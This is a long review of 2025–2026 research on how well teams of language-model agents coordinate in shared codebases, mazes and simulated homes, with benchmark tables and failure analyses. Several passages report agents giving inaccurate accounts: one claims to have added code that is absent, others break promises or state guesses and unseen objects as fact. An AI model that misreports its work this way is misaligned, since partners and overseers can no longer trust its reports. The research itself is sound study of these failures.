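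The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about where to make their edits. Agent 1 announced that it would change lines 1161 to 1230 and told Agent 2 to put its option directly after the new one. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish, although it had no way of seeing the finished code. In the end, Agent 2 wrote both options into its own copy to avoid a conflict. In its status message, Agent 2 gave the default for case_sensitive as True. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy, and the task failed.

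Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents had agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do, and that one message stating the default would have prevented the failure. But they also report that Agent 1 had mentioned that the default should match the sort function, so a message would have helped only if Agent 2 took notice of it.

The instructions are probably part of the reason some agents spent 3,000 words on line numbers. They told both agents to prevent any merge conflict, give exact line numbers and coordinate "line-by-line", but didn't mention agreeing on values or behaviour.

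### How much the pairs lost

The table shows what percentage of the 652 tasks each model completed, calculated from the paper's counts. Both agents in each pair used the same model.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
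| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Khatua and colleagues describe the first two rows as about 25% success, roughly half the rate of a single agent. But their abstract gives an average loss of 30%, the figure other researchers tend to quote. They don't show how they calculated it, and it looks too low. Adding up the counts for all five models gives a loss of 46%. The paper's appendix gives 41%, after sorting the tasks into ten levels of difficulty so that the most common level doesn't dominate. The abstract of the later conference version gives "at least 30%", which is consistent with all of these figures.

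The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination only when the coding is easy. On the hardest tasks, single agents rarely succeeded either, so working in pairs could not lower the success rate much.

### What the messages changed

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without letting the agents send messages. For GPT-5, ordinary merging produced a working program in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without them. But when the researchers also used their other two merging methods, both figures were 27.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better without messages (27.3% versus 25.9%), and no model benefited significantly from them. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which mostly made their code easier to merge.

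When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and asked fewer questions for each plan they stated. This doesn't prove that planning early prevents conflicts, because the researchers didn't choose which agents planned. Agents may find it easier to state a plan when the two features are easy to keep apart, although the pattern held at seven of eight levels of difficulty.

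### Why the pairs failed

To find the causes, the researchers read the records of 50 failed attempts. In 21 of them (42%), one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 16 (32%), an agent didn't do what it had promised, as also happened in the negotiations over wood and stone. In the remaining 13 (26%), the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. With so few cases, the order of these causes could easily be different in another sample.

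In one failure, Agent A was adding a pattern that recognises a type of identifier written in curly braces. It warned Agent B that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. The merged program kept B's version, which left out the braces, and A's tests failed. B had evidently read the warning, since its reply mentioned A's work, but it didn't conclude that it should leave that part alone.

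Agents had trouble telling when their partners had broken a promise. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the code wasn't there and its partner had no way to look. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models ignore each other's reports partly because companies train them to distrust claims they can't verify. They didn't test this, and some distrust was reasonable given how often the reports were wrong.

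On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each new agent brings a feature that must also pass its tests. If each feature worked 82.8% of the time, independently of the others, two features would both work in 68.6% of cases, three in 56.8% and four in 47.0%. The actual teams of three and four did worse than that, so the extra agents seem to have interfered with each other. But the test was small, used unusually easy tasks, and had no comparison with a single agent building three or four features.

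### Is a single agent a fair comparison?

The single agent has an advantage, which the CooperBench documentation describes as "perfect information about both features". It can see all the code and never has to ask what another agent is doing. A pair could do worse than the single agent even if the two cooperate well, simply because dividing the work is inefficient.

In the October 2026 conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at tasks where each agent could complete its own feature when working alone. The coding wasn't too hard for the agents, but the best models still failed about half the time when working in pairs. The researchers also had pairs of human developers work under the same restrictions. The developers solved nine out of ten tasks, compared with three out of ten for the agents. Even if there were only ten tasks, a difference that large would be unlikely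 to arise by chance.

The human result shows that people who communicate well can manage the divided task, but not which part of the single agent's advantage the models lacked. A newer experiment separates some of those parts.

### Knowing the partner's task and seeing the partner's code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents working for two developers who may not know about each other. Its 155 tasks are of two kinds. In the contradictory tasks, the two requests call for different changes to the same piece of code. For example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, the other wants it in descending order, and each agent rewrites the same line to do only what its own developer asked. In the complementary tasks, the two parts have to fit together. One agent may write a function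 that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, which stores data differently.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the tasks. The table shows how often the final program met both requests.

| How the agents worked | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent directing a helper for each request | 58% | 77% |
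| Two agents in turn, the second starting from the first one's code | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, told that a partner exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, with the best of four messaging set-ups | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, with messages and the partner's request | 56% | 83% |

Pairs that started with both requests did nearly as well as the single agent. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from each agent not knowing the other's request, but agents with a messaging channel could have sent each other their requests at the start. OpenAI's o1-preview made a similar mistake in the persuasion game MindGames, where it could have asked for the facts it needed but usually didn't.

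The prompt that revealed the partner's request also told both agents to solve the two problems together, so each could have tried to do the whole job. On contradictory tasks, these pairs used 2.74 times as many tokens as the single agent. Some of their success may have come from duplicated work instead of better coordination.

Mediratta and colleagues read the messages and found that the agents usually discussed the right subjects. But some agents read messages too late or not at all, and some agreed on a good design and then failed to carry it out. In some pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. In others, even a change of style, such as reordering imported files, caused a conflict.

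Taking turns raised success on contradictory tasks from 16% to 54% while using almost the same number of tokens. The second agent can read its partner's code instead of having to predict it. But agents have to wait their turn, which would be impractical with hundreds of developers.

Agents that read the code also didn't always understand why it was there. When Mediratta and colleagues let some agents see the history of edits, including who had made them, the share of turns in which an agent overwrote its predecessor's work rose from 15% to 30%. Judging from the transcripts, agents often compared the earlier edits with their own request, took them for failed attempts at it and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. An agent that asked what the other developer had wanted would have had less reason to delete the edits.

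The results don't depend on one model. Averaged over six combinations of downloadable models and agent software, a single agent succeeded on 60% of contradictory tasks. Two agents also succeeded on 60% when they worked in turn, but on 19% when they worked at the same time, unaware of each other.

### Later runs of CooperBench

The loss also persisted in a newer model on the original tasks. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, report that on 47 CooperBench tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded 26 times and a pair 13 times. Their system, Relic, raised the pair's result to 28, which is well above 13 but not reliably better than the single agent.

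Relic lets a team of agents propose rules after something goes wrong, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes code that others depend on. Once the team adopts a rule, the software running the agents enforces it. In a separate experiment on larger programming jobs, teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents met 22.2% of the requirements with enforced rules and 15.0% when the rules existed only as text for the agents to read. One would expect this result if agents often agree to something sensible and then don't do it.

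Since the first paper, the project has also let agents share a repository, from which they can fetch each other's code, or work as a team with a leader and a shared task list. Du and colleagues report success rates of 59.1% for the best earlier system with a shared repository, 74.4% for the best with a leader and 79.1% for Relic.

These figures are not directly comparable with the original 25%, and they don't show that the problem is nearly solved. Du and colleagues first excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. CooperBench's documentation also describes a different scoring method, in which each agent's own code has to pass its tests, whereas the original paper tested the merged program. The three newer figures are easier to compare with each other, and they suggest that organisation makes a considerable difference.

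In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the CooperBench researchers say that better prompts won't solve the problem and that companies will have to train models to collaborate. Agents that have to cooperate freely may well need such training. But Relic's rules and the results from taking turns show that developers can recover much of the loss without retraining the models.

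### Teams of coding agents in practice

*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that several coding agents are commonly active in the same repository, and examines 715 pairs of changes they submitted. In 47.3% of the merge conflicts, the two agents had edited different files. This can happen when the copies they started from already differed. To prevent conflicts, agents therefore need to start from up-to-date copies as well as work on separate files.

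Companies have described similar problems. Du and colleagues recount an August 2026 report by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found unexpected changes in shared code. It suspected its own helper agents and told those acting as research advisers to read files but not change them. Anthropic has reported that a new coding session has no memory of earlier ones, so it has to guess at undocumented, half-finished work. Structured handovers help but add work.

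Assigning roles doesn't ensure that the work gets finished. In one of Du and colleagues' trials, a team with assigned roles and peer review approved 168 pieces of code but added only two sets of changes to the main program. A team using Relic's rules approved 118 pieces and added 76 sets of changes.

Still, teams sometimes do better than single agents. Over all the trials, teams without enforced rules met 16.0% of the requirements, compared with 8.2% for single agents, but they used about 13 times as many tokens. These jobs were much larger than adding one feature to a library. *TeamBench* (2026), which tests agents with strictly separate roles, also reports that teams improve results when a single agent struggles and worsen them when it already performs well. One agent can handle two CooperBench features, so a pair there has the extra work of coordinating and gains little from dividing the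 task.

TeamBench also includes 40 sessions with people. Human teams tried to find out what information they were missing, while people paired with agents often approved the agents' work quickly. Having a person on the team therefore does not reliably guard against the failures above.

### The same loss in a maze

Coding agents can fail together for reasons specific to software, such as how merging works. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by testing 32 models on small mazes. Each maze is a six-by-six grid drawn in text, and the shortest route usually takes seven to nine steps. Two agents each receive a copy with about half the cells hidden, and together the copies show the whole maze. The agents may talk however they like for up to 50 turns, but they must agree on every move. Another model then reads the conversation and extracts the route.

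The score measures how close they came to the goal:

$$\text{score} = \frac{a - b}{a}$$

Here $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and $b$ is the remaining distance from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short, they score 0.75. A pair that wanders away from the goal can score below zero.

Davidson and colleagues used two baselines. In the first, a single agent solved the maze from a complete map. In the second, it had to combine two half-empty copies of the map. About half the models were nearly perfect with the complete map, and about a third did clearly worse with the two half-empty ones. Almost all of them did worse again when paired with a copy of themselves. The second baseline already includes combining the maps, so this further loss comes from having to do it in conversation. But a single agent could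 also review its whole route, while a pair had to agree on the route move by move.

The conversations show how easily agents can wrongly assume they understand each other. In one, both agents ran on Grok-3. The first gave each cell's row and then its column without stating the order, and the second read the numbers as column and then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing seemed wrong at first. But (1,2) was an open path on one agent's map and a wall on the other's.

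Who spoke first made a large difference. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, they scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did. In its opening message, o3 typically defined the coordinates, stated the starting position and asked for the missing cells. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. The score also rose substantially when o3 wrote only the opening message and two weaker agents finished the maze. o3 helped less the later it joined the conversation.

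This is better evidence that a clear opening helps than the CooperBench figures on early plans, because the researchers decided who went first. It also suggests that some weaker models can work together reasonably well once someone else has set the terms.

Agents may also lose information by telling each other only which move they prefer. "Go left" sounds the same from an agent that is 55% sure as from one that is 95% sure. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show why this matters with a simplified problem. Alice and Bob have to decide whether to take an action, and the probability that it is right depends on three hidden facts, each worth +1 or −1:

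$$p = 0.5 + 0.20\,b_1 + 0.15\,b_1 b_2 + 0.10\,b_1 b_2 b_3$$

Alice knows $b_1$ and $b_3$, and Bob knows $b_2$. Suppose $b_1$ and $b_3$ are +1 and $b_2$ is −1, which makes the true probability 45%, so they shouldn't act. Alice starts at 70%, because the last two terms average to zero when she doesn't know $b_2$. If she says only "act", Bob infers that $b_1$ is +1 and arrives at 55%, so he says "act" too. Alice learns nothing, because Bob would have said the same if $b_2$ had been +1. She stays at 70%, and they wrongly act. If Bob says "55%" instead, she can infer that $b_2$ is −1 and correct the estimate to 45%. Exchanging only preferred actions leads to the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

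The method works only if the stated probabilities are accurate, so that an agent's "70%" turns out right about 70% of the time. When Shi, Hussing and colleagues tried it with language models in the maze, the models' stated probabilities were often no more useful than a plain choice of move. The models did consistently better after the researchers corrected the probabilities using the results of earlier conversations.

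## Household tasks in which each agent knows different facts

The agents in the mazes had up to 50 turns to talk, and the coding agents could message each other at any time. People who share a home often coordinate with much less communication, by noticing what the others are doing or leaving a short note. In 2026, researchers tested language models under similar conditions in simulated houses. Leading models completed from about 5% to 95% of the tasks, depending on the test. Much of that variation seems to come from how the researchers chose the tasks and how much each agent could see.

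### Private facts, few messages and closed rooms

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks in simulated 3D homes, most of them for three agents. In each task, all the agents receive the same general instruction, such as getting the house ready for an inspection, and each also receives private facts. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs on, while another knows where the object is now. Every task limits the number of messages and closes some rooms to some agents. In 57% of the tasks, agents can message only certain partners. Half the tasks also give agents private goals.

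The private facts never include advice on how to coordinate. In early trials, Juneja and colleagues found that agents simply followed such advice. When they later relaxed this rule as an experiment, the average pass rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. The agents could evidently pass on a fact when told whom to tell, so part of their difficulty was working that out themselves.

A run succeeds on the functional measure if the house ends up in the right state, for example with a bowl on the table and a cabinet open. For the literal measure, the agents answer questions after the run about what their partners know.

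### Knowing that a partner knows

Juneja and colleagues write $K_a(\varphi)$ for "agent $a$ knows $\varphi$", which is true if the agent has seen $\varphi$ or another agent has mentioned it. One of their goals looks like this:

$$\text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table}) \ \wedge\ K_0\big(K_1(\text{on}(\text{bowl}, \text{table}))\big) \ \wedge\ \text{open}(\text{cabinet})$$

The goal requires the bowl to be on the table, agent 0 to know that agent 1 knows this, and the cabinet to be open. Its depth is two because one $K$ is inside another, the same nesting as in a second-order story question. The deepest goals in the test set have a depth of three.

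Agent 1 is in the room with the table and can send agent 0 two messages. In one valid plan, agent 1 puts the bowl on the table, sees it there, and tells agent 0 first where the bowl is and then that agent 1 knows where it is. Another agent opens the cabinet. A person would need only one message, since "I've put the bowl on the table" also reveals that the speaker knows where the bowl is. The planning program that checks whether tasks are solvable treats the bowl's location and agent 1's knowledge of it as separate facts.

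The completion score ignores the parts of the goal that contain $K$, which are used only for the questions at the end. Agents could therefore complete this task without exchanging any messages. To prevent that, the instructions for writing tasks require at least one physical action that depends on another agent's information. Completion mainly tests whether a fact reached the agent that needed it, while the questions test nested knowledge more directly.

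Agents could also fail a task simply because the housework is hard. Juneja and colleagues therefore ran every candidate task with all the private facts revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. But they don't report how well each of the seven models they later compared would do with everything revealed. A weaker model might fail some of the tasks because it navigates the house badly.

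### A message that came too late

In one failed run, a picture frame had to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knew this but couldn't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knew that the frame was on a stool in the closet but couldn't enter the closet. Agent 2 could enter both rooms but knew neither fact.

Agent 0 only had to pass on the cabinet number, but it spent the first four turns searching for objects and moving between rooms. On turn 5, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it there. Agent 2 did so on turn 10 and asked whether everything else was finished. Agent 1 used its last message to confirm that it was. Agent 0 did not mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the run was about to end.

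Juneja and colleagues blame agent 0 for not realising that its partners would guess. Agent 1 is also partly to blame, because it passed on a guess as fact, which gave agent 2 no reason to check.

They read the records of 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. In seven, an agent withheld a fact until its partner had acted on a wrong guess, as happened with the frame. In eight, an agent did its job but never told a partner who needed to know. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. One knew which table a glass belonged on but could reach only one partner. It tried twice to message someone it couldn't reach, and between those attempts it sent its only successful message, about a less important fact. The remaining breakdowns involved private goals or requests that a partner couldn't carry out.

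The figure of 37 is probably too high. Failing to tell a partner that the fridge is open can't by itself make a run fail, because only the state of the fridge counts. In the example, the agents were also still missing a bottle shortly before they stopped. In another case, the team needed the fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. It announced that it would close the fridge and did. That agent may have understood its partners well and preferred its own goal. Juneja and colleagues also count it as a failure when agents declare such a conflict at the start, which many people would consider good teamwork.

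### What the 0% means

On the harder half of the test set, no model completed any task in all three runs. The models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly on average, but that figure is an average over single runs, so the two results use different standards. The table gives both kinds of score for each half of the test set. The first figure in each cell is the single-run success rate, and the second is the share of tasks on which the model succeeded in all three runs.

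| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% / 12.5% | 27.5% / 12.5% | 6.7% / 0% | 63.3% / 37.5% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% / 22.5% | 27.5% / 12.5% | 4.2% / 0% | 42.5% / 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% / 5.0% | 17.5% / 0% | 3.3% / 0% | 44.2% / 15.0% |
| o3 | 12.5% / 0% | 34.2% / 15.0% | 5.0% / 0% | 52.5% / 25.0% |
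| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8% / 0% | 5.0% / 0% | 5.8% / 0% | 44.2% / 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8% / 0% | 21.7% / 2.5% | 3.3% / 0% | 31.7% / 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 8.3% / 0% | 36.7% / 5.0% |
| Average | 18.7% / 5.7% | 19.1% / 6.1% | 5.2% / 0% | 45.0% / 16.4% |

On the hard tasks, there is a gap between answering and acting by either criterion. On the standard tasks, the gap disappears on average, and both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered questions correctly. Part of the gap on the hard tasks arises because the models answered more than twice as many questions correctly there as on the standard tasks. Those questions were apparently easier, and the paper doesn't explain why.

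Even 45% is less than half, so the agents in many failed runs may not have known what their partners knew. The paper also doesn't report how often a model failed a task despite answering the questions about it correctly. So the result is weaker evidence than SimpleToM's that models fail to use what they know. In SimpleToM, models correctly identified what Mary didn't know but then mispredicted what she would do.

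Requiring three successes adds little information on the hard tasks because the single-run scores are so low. A model with a 5% chance of success in every run would succeed in all three runs on about one task in 8,000. The seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 attempts, and a model completed the same task more than once in only two cases. This is about what we would expect if every attempt had the same small chance of success.

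On the standard tasks, the three-run scores are more informative. Gemini-Flash completed 70.0% of the tasks in at least one of three runs but only 22.5% in all three. The first figure is a better measure of what the model is capable of, but the second would matter most to someone choosing a household robot.

The scores also rest on fewer tasks than the 150 per half described in the paper. Gemini-Pro completed 62.5% of the standard tasks at least once, which would be 93.75 tasks out of 150. The percentages fit 40 tasks in each half, 22 of them cooperative and 18 with private goals. The margins of error fit 40 tasks as well. Gemini-Pro's 39.2% has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is right for 120 attempts (three at each of 40 tasks), while 450 attempts would give about 2.3. In addition, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2 have incomplete results, and Juneja and colleagues counted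 every missing attempt as a failure.

### Tests that become harder as models improve

The hard tasks were deliberately made difficult. An AI coding agent wrote each new task after studying examples from the existing pool. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard tasks and 90% of those used for the hard tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the system accepted a new task only if the model used for checking failed it under normal conditions and passed it once all the private facts were shared.

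The hard tasks were modeled on examples that some of the tested models had failed, so the 0% score is a poor estimate of how often these models would fail at ordinary housework. But the Gemini models and o3, whose failures weren't used to create the hard tasks, did about as badly on them as the models whose failures were used. Models from different companies evidently share many weaknesses.

Regenerating the tasks prevents developers from training a model on the answers in advance, and each finished task costs only about $10. But scores from different rounds aren't comparable. A model that scores 5% on next year's tasks may still be far better than the models of 2026. For this reason, Juneja and colleagues suggest keeping the old tasks so that researchers can see which weaknesses have disappeared.

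A later experiment didn't select its tasks this way and had very different results. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, adapted an existing set of household tasks so that two agents had different information. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 95% of 40 tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 92.5%. Three small Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, completed 12.5%, 5% and 55%, respectively.

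These models are newer than most of those tested on EnactToM, but they had an easier job. Each model reads the whole record of events and assigns work to the agents. It still has to keep track of what each agent has seen, but it doesn't have to wait for a partner to share a cabinet number. The experiments don't show how much of the difference comes from the newer models, the fuller information or the choice of tasks.

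Yin and colleagues also gave the models a correct list of what each agent believed. This raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate to 75%, so some of its failures came from not knowing the agents' beliefs. The 9-billion model completed only 2.5% of tasks with the list, although it almost always answered correctly when asked where an agent would look for an object. In 35 of its 40 runs, it never gave either agent anything to do. A model can therefore fail at joint work for reasons that have little to do with understanding its partners.

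### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Two agents may work well together because one understands the other's plans, or just because it can see what the other is doing. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities using 1,000 household tasks from the PARTNR collection. A robot and a simulated human, both run by the same language model, do jobs such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Both know the layout of the house but have to find the objects. Only the simulated human can clean things, fill them, or switch them on or off. The agents can't send messages.

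The researchers switched three kinds of help on and off:

- **Seeing:** when the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0", along with the objects its partner can currently see.
- **Sharing:** when they are in the same room, software merges their records of where every object is, without saying which agent supplied what.
- **Predicting:** before choosing its own action, each agent has to reason about its partner's next action and name it.

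This gives eight combinations, which they tested on four models. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of tasks completed without prediction, followed by the percentage completed with prediction.

| Help available | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither seeing nor sharing | 60.9 / 55.0 | 76.0 / 72.9 | 80.4 / 76.0 | 82.3 / 75.2 |
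| Sharing | 54.3 / 56.2 | 76.9 / 72.1 | 79.9 / 75.8 | 82.2 / 75.6 |
| Seeing | 58.8 / 56.6 | 76.2 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 79.1 | 83.6 / 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 / 57.2 | 77.5 / 72.8 | 81.1 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 80.0 |

Seeing and sharing mostly saved work and time. With seeing alone, the share of actions that moved objects unnecessarily fell from 44.3% to 33.0% for Gemini and from 38.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek. With sharing alone, Gemini finished in 25% fewer simulator steps and DeepSeek in 23% fewer. Neither kind of help changed the completion rate much. Most differences among the first figures in each column are one or two points and could be due to chance, because the researchers ran each combination only once.

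The exception is Llama 3.1 8B, which did worst when it received shared facts but couldn't see its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that objects appeared or moved in its records without any sign that the partner was dealing with them, so it treated them as new work. They didn't test this, but they suggest labelling shared facts with their source, which would be easy to try.

The agents divided the work in much the same way in every run, with the robot doing between 52% and 61% of the subtasks. Even with the larger share, the robot usually finished first, and the simulated human carried on alone. Seeing and sharing mainly shortened the time the human spent working alone.

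### Why predicting made things worse

Predicting the partner's action lowered the completion rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The only increase was for Llama 3.1 8B with sharing alone, and it was small enough to be due to chance.

The models often mispredicted their partner's actions. Szlatincsán and colleagues first counted a prediction as correct if it matched either what the partner was already doing or what it did next. Even by this lenient rule, and ignoring which object was involved, the models named the right kind of action only 28% to 56% of the time. The rule also gave credit for recognising an action already under way, for example if an agent saw its partner walking across the living room and predicted that it would walk to the table. When the researchers counted only the partner's next action, accuracy fell by more than a third on average, and the best result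 was about 35%.

An agent that acts on a wrong prediction may leave a job undone because it expects its partner to do it. The results fit this explanation fairly well. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the agents moved fewer objects unnecessarily when they had to predict, so they seem to have given way to each other too often instead of colliding. DeepSeek also lost fewer points from predicting as its predictions improved. With neither seeing nor sharing, its robot predicted the kind of action correctly 27.9% of the time and lost 7.1 points. With both, it was correct 49.0% of the time and lost 2.4 points. But the Llama models' losses did not shrink as their predictions improved.

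Predicting its partner's move first helped GPT-4 in Battle of the Sexes, where the partner alternated between two options and was easy to predict. In the household tasks, partners had 9 or 14 kinds of action available, with dozens of objects, rooms and pieces of furniture. Asking a model for a prediction first probably helps only when the model can predict accurately.

The set-up may also have put predicting at a disadvantage. Each model could write at most 250 tokens per decision. With predicting, it had a longer prompt and had to fit reasoning about two agents into the same limit. Some of the loss could come from the model having less room to reason about its own next step. The experiment doesn't show how a reasoning model would perform with more room.

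The researchers also gave the two Llama models complete and current information about every object in the house. Predicting still lowered the completion rate in all four comparisons, although by only 1.6 and 0.6 percentage points for the larger model. Without predicting or seeing, the larger model finished 43% sooner than before, but its unnecessary moves fell only from 39.4% to 35.6% of its actions. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that most of the wasted work comes from a failure to coordinate. They may be right, but they didn't test an agent working alone, which might also make unnecessary moves.

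### Telling each other what they have seen

Sharing in this experiment was perfect because software copied the facts directly from one agent's records to the other's. Real partners have to put what they know into words. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), agents in PARTNR houses could send each other free-form messages. The agents ran on older models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

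The messages did stop the agents from duplicating each other's choices. Without messages, when both agents were choosing at once, they picked the same action on the same object 94% of the time. With messages, they did so 1.5% of the time. But the share of tasks completed fell from 70.6% to 52.9%, and it also fell for the two other models. When sending a message no longer used up a turn, the agents wrote more than three times as many and completed only 41.2%. (These percentages don't fit the 80 tasks the paper reports, though they would fit 51, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

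The main problem seems to have been what the messages said. Between 60% and 69% of the things the agents mentioned were things neither had seen at that point. Some of these mentions were plans or guesses about what they would find, but a partner could easily mistake them for facts, as agent 2 did with cabinet 40. Agents also stopped early after a partner confirmed that a job was done. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür calculated that, without the unseen items, the messages would have made the agents' beliefs about the house more similar.

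### Does good teamwork show theory of mind?

A team can do well without its agents understanding each other's minds. In the experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 completed the most tasks. But in the condition with neither seeing nor sharing, its robot predicted its partner less well than the robot run by Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model at the tasks. DeepSeek was probably better at planning its own work. In the tasks adapted by Yin and colleagues, a fixed script, which sent the agents to explore first, completed 39 of 43 tasks, about the same share as the best models.

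A model's remarks about its partner are also weak evidence. When the prompt didn't ask for predictions, stronger models mentioned their partners more often, from about 10% of decisions for the robot controlled by Llama 3.1 8B to 39% for the one controlled by DeepSeek. When the prompt required predictions, the rates rose to between 55% and 100%, but the agents usually completed less.

Szlatincsán and colleagues accept that they tested predictions of behaviour and never asked the agents about beliefs. Their results therefore can't show that the models lack theory of mind. They do show that agents can coordinate better by reacting to what a partner is visibly doing, which may be enough for much everyday housework.

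Tasks in which the right choice depends on what a partner believes would provide better evidence, but they are harder to build than one might expect. Yin and colleagues also had models schedule meetings for five people who knew different things about each other's calendars. The model had to find the optimal plan for each person given what that person knew. In one comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 identified everyone's beliefs correctly in all 455 cases but found the optimal plan in only 67.9% of them. A perfect planner that ignored beliefs and used the true calendars would have been right in 466 of 485 cases. In the other 19, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right 10 times.

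## Whether longer reasoning, partner models or training remove the failures

Reasoning models usually beat ordinary ones at Hanabi, but the two differ in more than how long they reason. To find what causes the failures, researchers have separately varied the length of a model's reasoning, how it models its partner, and its training. Longer reasoning helps on some tests and seems to hurt on others. Training on theory-of-mind stories greatly improves scores on similar stories but has not yet improved play with a partner. The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a modest change that makes an agent drop its current plan when its partner does something unexpected.

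### The same model with and without reasoning

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four ordinary ones on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM has stories like Sally's, with questions up to the fourth order. ToMATO has conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers emotions, desires and intentions as well as beliefs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for the ordinary model and then for the reasoning model. The Qwen3 rows are the fairest comparisons, because both scores in each row come from the same model, with its reasoning switched off and then on.

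| Ordinary model / reasoning model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off / on | 55.8 / 48.1 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 67.4 / 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, off / on | 58.6 / 68.0 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 75.4 / 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 76.3 / 80.1 |
| GPT-4o / o3 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 79.7 / 81.8 |

In every row, scores with reasoning were higher on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, while results on HiToM were mixed. The totals also don't show how many individual answers changed. Qwen3-32B solved 49 of the fourth-order HiToM questions only with reasoning and 39 only without it.

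o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. If too little reasoning were the problem, more effort should have helped most on HiToM, because its questions are deeply nested. The setting made almost no difference on the other two test sets, and it had made none for o1 on SimpleToM.

Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning is itself harmful because models drift away from correct first impressions, but a token limit may have cut off some replies before they reached an answer. The study limited replies to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is very roughly 8,000 characters of English, and DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

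The remedy that worked best also fits this explanation. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, which kept it from running out of room at 2,048, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. But 70.6% is also far above its score of 55.8% without reasoning, so a moderate amount of reasoning clearly helped it. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%. The evidence that a lot of reasoning does harm is much weaker than the evidence that some reasoning helps.

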